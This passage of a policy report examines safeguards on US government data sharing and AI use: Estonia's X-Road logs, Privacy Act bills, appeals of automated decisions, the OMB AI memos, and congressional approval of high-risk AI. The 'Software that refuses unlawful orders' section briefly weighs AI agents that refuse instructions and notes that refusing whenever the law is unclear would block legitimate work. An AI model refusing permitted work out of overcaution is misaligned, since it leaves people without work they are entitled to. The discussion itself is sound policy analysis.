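Trahan's office also wants judges to be able to order agencies to delete improperly obtained data and any AI models trained on it. Logging every export would make these orders easier to enforce.

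### Estonia's X-Road

Estonia has linked its government databases since 2001 without merging them. Under its X-Road system, each agency keeps its own records and runs a gateway to the others. If a clinic needs to know whether a patient has health insurance, its gateway sends a request directly to the insurance fund's gateway. The fund's gateway checks that the fund has allowed the clinic to ask, then returns the answer. Both gateways sign, time-stamp and log the exchange, so neither side can easily deny it later.

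Estonians can see some of these searches themselves. The Data Tracker, a tool on the state's web portal, lists institutions that have looked at a person's data, and the person can ask them why. Estonia has fined officials for looking people up out of curiosity. However, the tracker doesn't cover every database, and it omits some law-enforcement searches.

A log like this is better at exposing widespread snooping than at exposing a single search. If each person has an independent 2 percent chance of checking the log and recognizing an improper entry, an official who looks up 200 critics has a 98 percent chance of being noticed by at least one of them, compared with 2 percent for an official who looks up only one. Bulk checks are harder to judge from the log. If the government screened every voter, everyone would see the same entry, and nobody could tell from it whom officials had pursued afterward.

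Separate databases can also leak. In 2021 a hacker downloaded about 286,000 identity photos from an Estonian government database.

Estonia's X-Road would be hard to copy in the United States because the country has about 250 times as many people. Estonians use a single personal code across public services, but the American Social Security number was never meant to prove identity. American states also run Medicaid, food assistance and elections on their own systems, so connecting them would take long negotiations.

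The political difference is probably more important. On X-Road, the agency that holds a record decides who can query it, which is a check only if that agency can refuse. Coalitions usually govern Estonia, so different parties may run the ministries at each end of a request. An American president can order two federal agencies to share records, much as Trump did with the order on information silos. In a more divided country, each party would also have a stronger motive to put its own people in charge of checking the logs. The states are a better American example of separate custody, since most of them could and did withhold their complete voter files.

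### Amending the Privacy Act

Making these limits binding would probably require a new law. The *Privacy Act Modernization Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Oregon Democrat Ron Wyden, would amend the existing Privacy Act. Trahan's plan would replace more of it.

| | Current law | Wyden's bill | Trahan's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know exception | Covers agency staff whose duties require the record | Use must also fit a purpose in the agency's public notice | Abolished; access depends on an authorized purpose |
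| Who can add a purpose | The agency, by announcing a compatible "routine use" | The agency, but the use must also be reasonably necessary | Congress |
| Court orders under the Act | Only to correct or release a person's own record | Available for other violations too | Same, including orders to delete data |
| Damages | Proven financial loss | Also emotional harm, plus punitive damages | Also emotional harm; punitive damages suggested |

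The plans differ most over who can add a purpose. Under Wyden's bill, an agency would have to cite its legal authority for each purpose, but an executive order would count as that authority. A president could therefore still widen what staff are allowed to see, as long as the agency updated its notice. Trahan's plan would prevent executive orders from creating new purposes.

The drawback is that Congress would have to keep the list of purposes up to date. Trahan's office suggests starting with the routine uses that most agencies need, such as responding to a data breach. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to add a routine use that lets them send records to the Treasury to prevent improper payments. Trahan's office supports the aim but thinks Congress should be the one to permit sharing on that scale. Congress took almost four years to act on GAO's recommendation about sharing death records,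 so the objection that it may be too slow is serious.

Some reformers want to go further than the Wyden proposal. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called it incremental. In *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues for wider coverage and independent oversight.

The newest proposal, the Federal Data Stewardship Act, was introduced on December 3, 2026. According to *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (Office of Rep. April McClain Delaney, 2026), it would let courts order agencies to stop sharing data and would restore reports to Congress. On the dispute over who employed DOGE's staff, the bill only expresses "the sense of Congress" that the Act should apply to them whatever their employment status, which doesn't bind courts. All the named sponsors of this bill and Wyden's are Democrats, and both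 bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

### Decisions that people can contest

An agency that uses software to cut someone's benefit should tell them so, explain the reason and the data behind it, and let them appeal to a person who can reverse the decision. This need not cost much. If an agency makes 100,000 such decisions a year, a tenth of the people affected appeal, and each appeal takes three hours, the reviews would take 30,000 hours, or about 17 full-time reviewers.

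Individual appeals did little to stop Robodebt. Under a stronger rule, an agency that lost an appeal over a general method would have to publish the decision and recheck everyone else the method affected. The rule could also suspend collection until the appeal is over. But appeals are a poor way to detect selective enforcement, since each person normally sees only their own case.

### Software that refuses unlawful orders

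In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose designing AI agents to obey the law. Such an agent would follow its users' instructions but refuse any that required it to break the law.

The Social Security death list would have been fairly easy for an agent to judge, since the agency's own lawyers thought it was illegal. The DOGE team's access to Social Security records would have been much harder, because appeals judges who had months to consider it disagreed with one another. An agent might have granted that access if it refused only obvious violations, but refusing whenever the law was unclear would block a lot of legitimate work. Someone also has to tell the agent what the law means, and if it accepted the administration's legal opinions as final, the president's lawyers could get past a refusal by writing a new opinion.

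Even an agent that understood the law perfectly would carry out a harmful plan if it were legal. O'Keefe accepts this objection and suggests that government AI may also need good "character" to handle cases the rules don't cover. A statute can't easily define good character, but legislators could look for it in a particular system, as senators do when they question a nominee.

### Buying AI without getting locked in

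In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memo on buying AI, M-25-22, titled *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. It requires agencies to consider whether they could move their data and use it with other products, so that they don't become dependent on a single vendor. Since October 2025, it has also directed them to seek contract terms on knowledge transfer, portable data and models, and ownership, according to Nelson Mullins' *Trump Administration Issues Guidance on Use, Deployment and Procurement of AI*.

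Agencies need to test whether these terms work. Once a year, for example, an agency could move a small part of its work to a second supplier and see what breaks. Keeping two suppliers ready costs more than relying on one, but it could shorten a switch like the Pentagon's replacement of Claude, which took about seven months.

The agency also needs staff who can run the test. The Biden administration recruited at least 200 experts in AI and related work, according to Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists. Many were still on probation in 2025, which made them easy to dismiss, and the government also cut whole digital teams, including Homeland Security's AI Corps. A newer program, TechForce, hires early-career technologists for two-year terms. It may bring in useful skills, but many of its recruits will leave before the systems they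 work on need replacing.

In December 2025, OMB issued another purchasing memo, M-26-04, telling agencies to write the president's principles on truth-seeking and neutrality into contracts for language models.

### The rules for using AI

Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the other April 2025 memo (M-25-21), applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. An agency must test such a system before using it and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must also train staff, provide human oversight, and offer appeals or other remedies.

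If a high-impact system doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop or pause its use. It must also publicly report and explain any waivers, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that much of the structure, including agencies' chief AI officers and AI governance boards, dates from the Biden administration. But Langevin found that the new memo dropped the duty to notify the public in plain language and people's option to avoid some automated decisions.

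The rules also have large exceptions. They don't cover AI in national security systems, and small, temporary pilots are exempt from the full requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would "create an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's work. The same officer is also supposed to promote the agency's AI goals, so the two duties may conflict. The memo gives the public no legal rights, so someone harmed when an agency breaks the rules would have to find another law to sue under.

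Langevin compared four agencies' published plans for following the memo. Homeland Security and the General Services Administration did not disclose whether they had granted any waivers. The Labor Department and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C. expected to grant none, although the small agency was still writing its waiver procedure. Langevin worries most that well-funded agencies will develop strong safeguards while others struggle. Four plans are weak evidence about what agencies do in practice, but compliance was hard to verify even before Trump's second term. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions required under earlier federal AI policies.

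Agencies also have some room to decide what counts as high-impact. In August 2026, OPM advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Such software may still have a large influence if it ranks the applications that the hiring official reads, though an agency could defend OPM's view by pointing out that the official makes the final choice.

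### Approval by Congress

O'Keefe's May 2026 proposal would require Congress to approve the most dangerous systems before the executive can use them.

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", areas where abuse could threaten the constitutional order and would be hard to remedy afterward. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.
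2. A law bans AI in these areas by default, with civil and criminal penalties for officials who willfully break the ban and vendors who willfully help them. The law exempts narrow AI tools, as well as testing and development, for which Congress provides a generous budget.
3. The president sends Congress a detailed proposal for a particular system. It describes the models, safeguards and test results, and specifies who can use the system, for what, and which later changes would be allowed.
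4. Congress negotiates and passes an ordinary bill approving that system. The bill can include an expiry date, require regular reports, or cancel the approval if officials ignore a safeguard. Everything else in the protected areas stays banned.

A new Congressional AI Research Office would help legislators evaluate the proposals. It would have separate majority and minority staff and some nonpartisan experts. It could also run its own tests, including on classified systems. O'Keefe doesn't want Congress to depend on the executive for this information.

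O'Keefe takes seriously the objection that Congress is too gridlocked and polarized to do the job, but thinks that automating the executive without stronger oversight would be disastrous. Such detailed control has some precedent, since early Congresses set troop numbers and even soldiers' daily rations. Under a default ban, gridlock would leave investigation and prosecution to humans, which is tolerable as long as they can keep up with criminals who use AI.

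After approval, however, gridlock would help the executive. A president could veto a bill to withdraw permission, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. An expiry date solves this problem by making the president return to Congress for renewal. The expiry date wouldn't help much if the president's party controlled Congress and approved everything, although the minority's experts could at least publicize the risks.

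The ban could also make the state less able to do useful work. O'Keefe tries to limit this by excluding many agencies and exempting narrow tools. But these exemptions would also leave out much of what has caused concern so far. Medicare's prior-authorization pilot and the SAVE checks on voters fall outside the suggested areas, and the tax agency's address-matching script was ordinary software. Congress could broaden the list of areas, but it would then have to vote on many more systems.

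### Safeguards that depend on the executive

Most of these protections rely on the executive they are supposed to restrain. The OMB memos are the clearest example, since M-25-21 replaced a Biden-era memo and a future budget director could replace it just as easily. A statute is harder to remove, but officials still have to enforce it. The Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute someone for violating the Privacy Act or O'Keefe's ban, and the president could pardon anyone convicted.

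Watchdogs inside the executive branch are vulnerable too. Within days of returning to office, Trump fired 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In June 2025 he replaced the Education Department's acting inspector general after she told Congress that officials had refused or delayed her requests for information. Trahan's office concludes that Congress should put privacy oversight in the legislative branch, either in a new body or in GAO.

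Moving the watchdog would protect its staff from dismissal by the president, but it wouldn't make agencies cooperate. The new body's legal opinions wouldn't be binding, and several agencies have already failed to answer GAO's questions about DOGE. Congress could withhold money from an agency that refused, but only if enough members were willing to confront the president.

Safeguards are harder to evade if they keep working without the executive's help. If an agency has to send its logs to Congress every day, Congress will notice if they stop arriving. If permission to use a system expires, officials who want to keep using it lawfully have to ask again.
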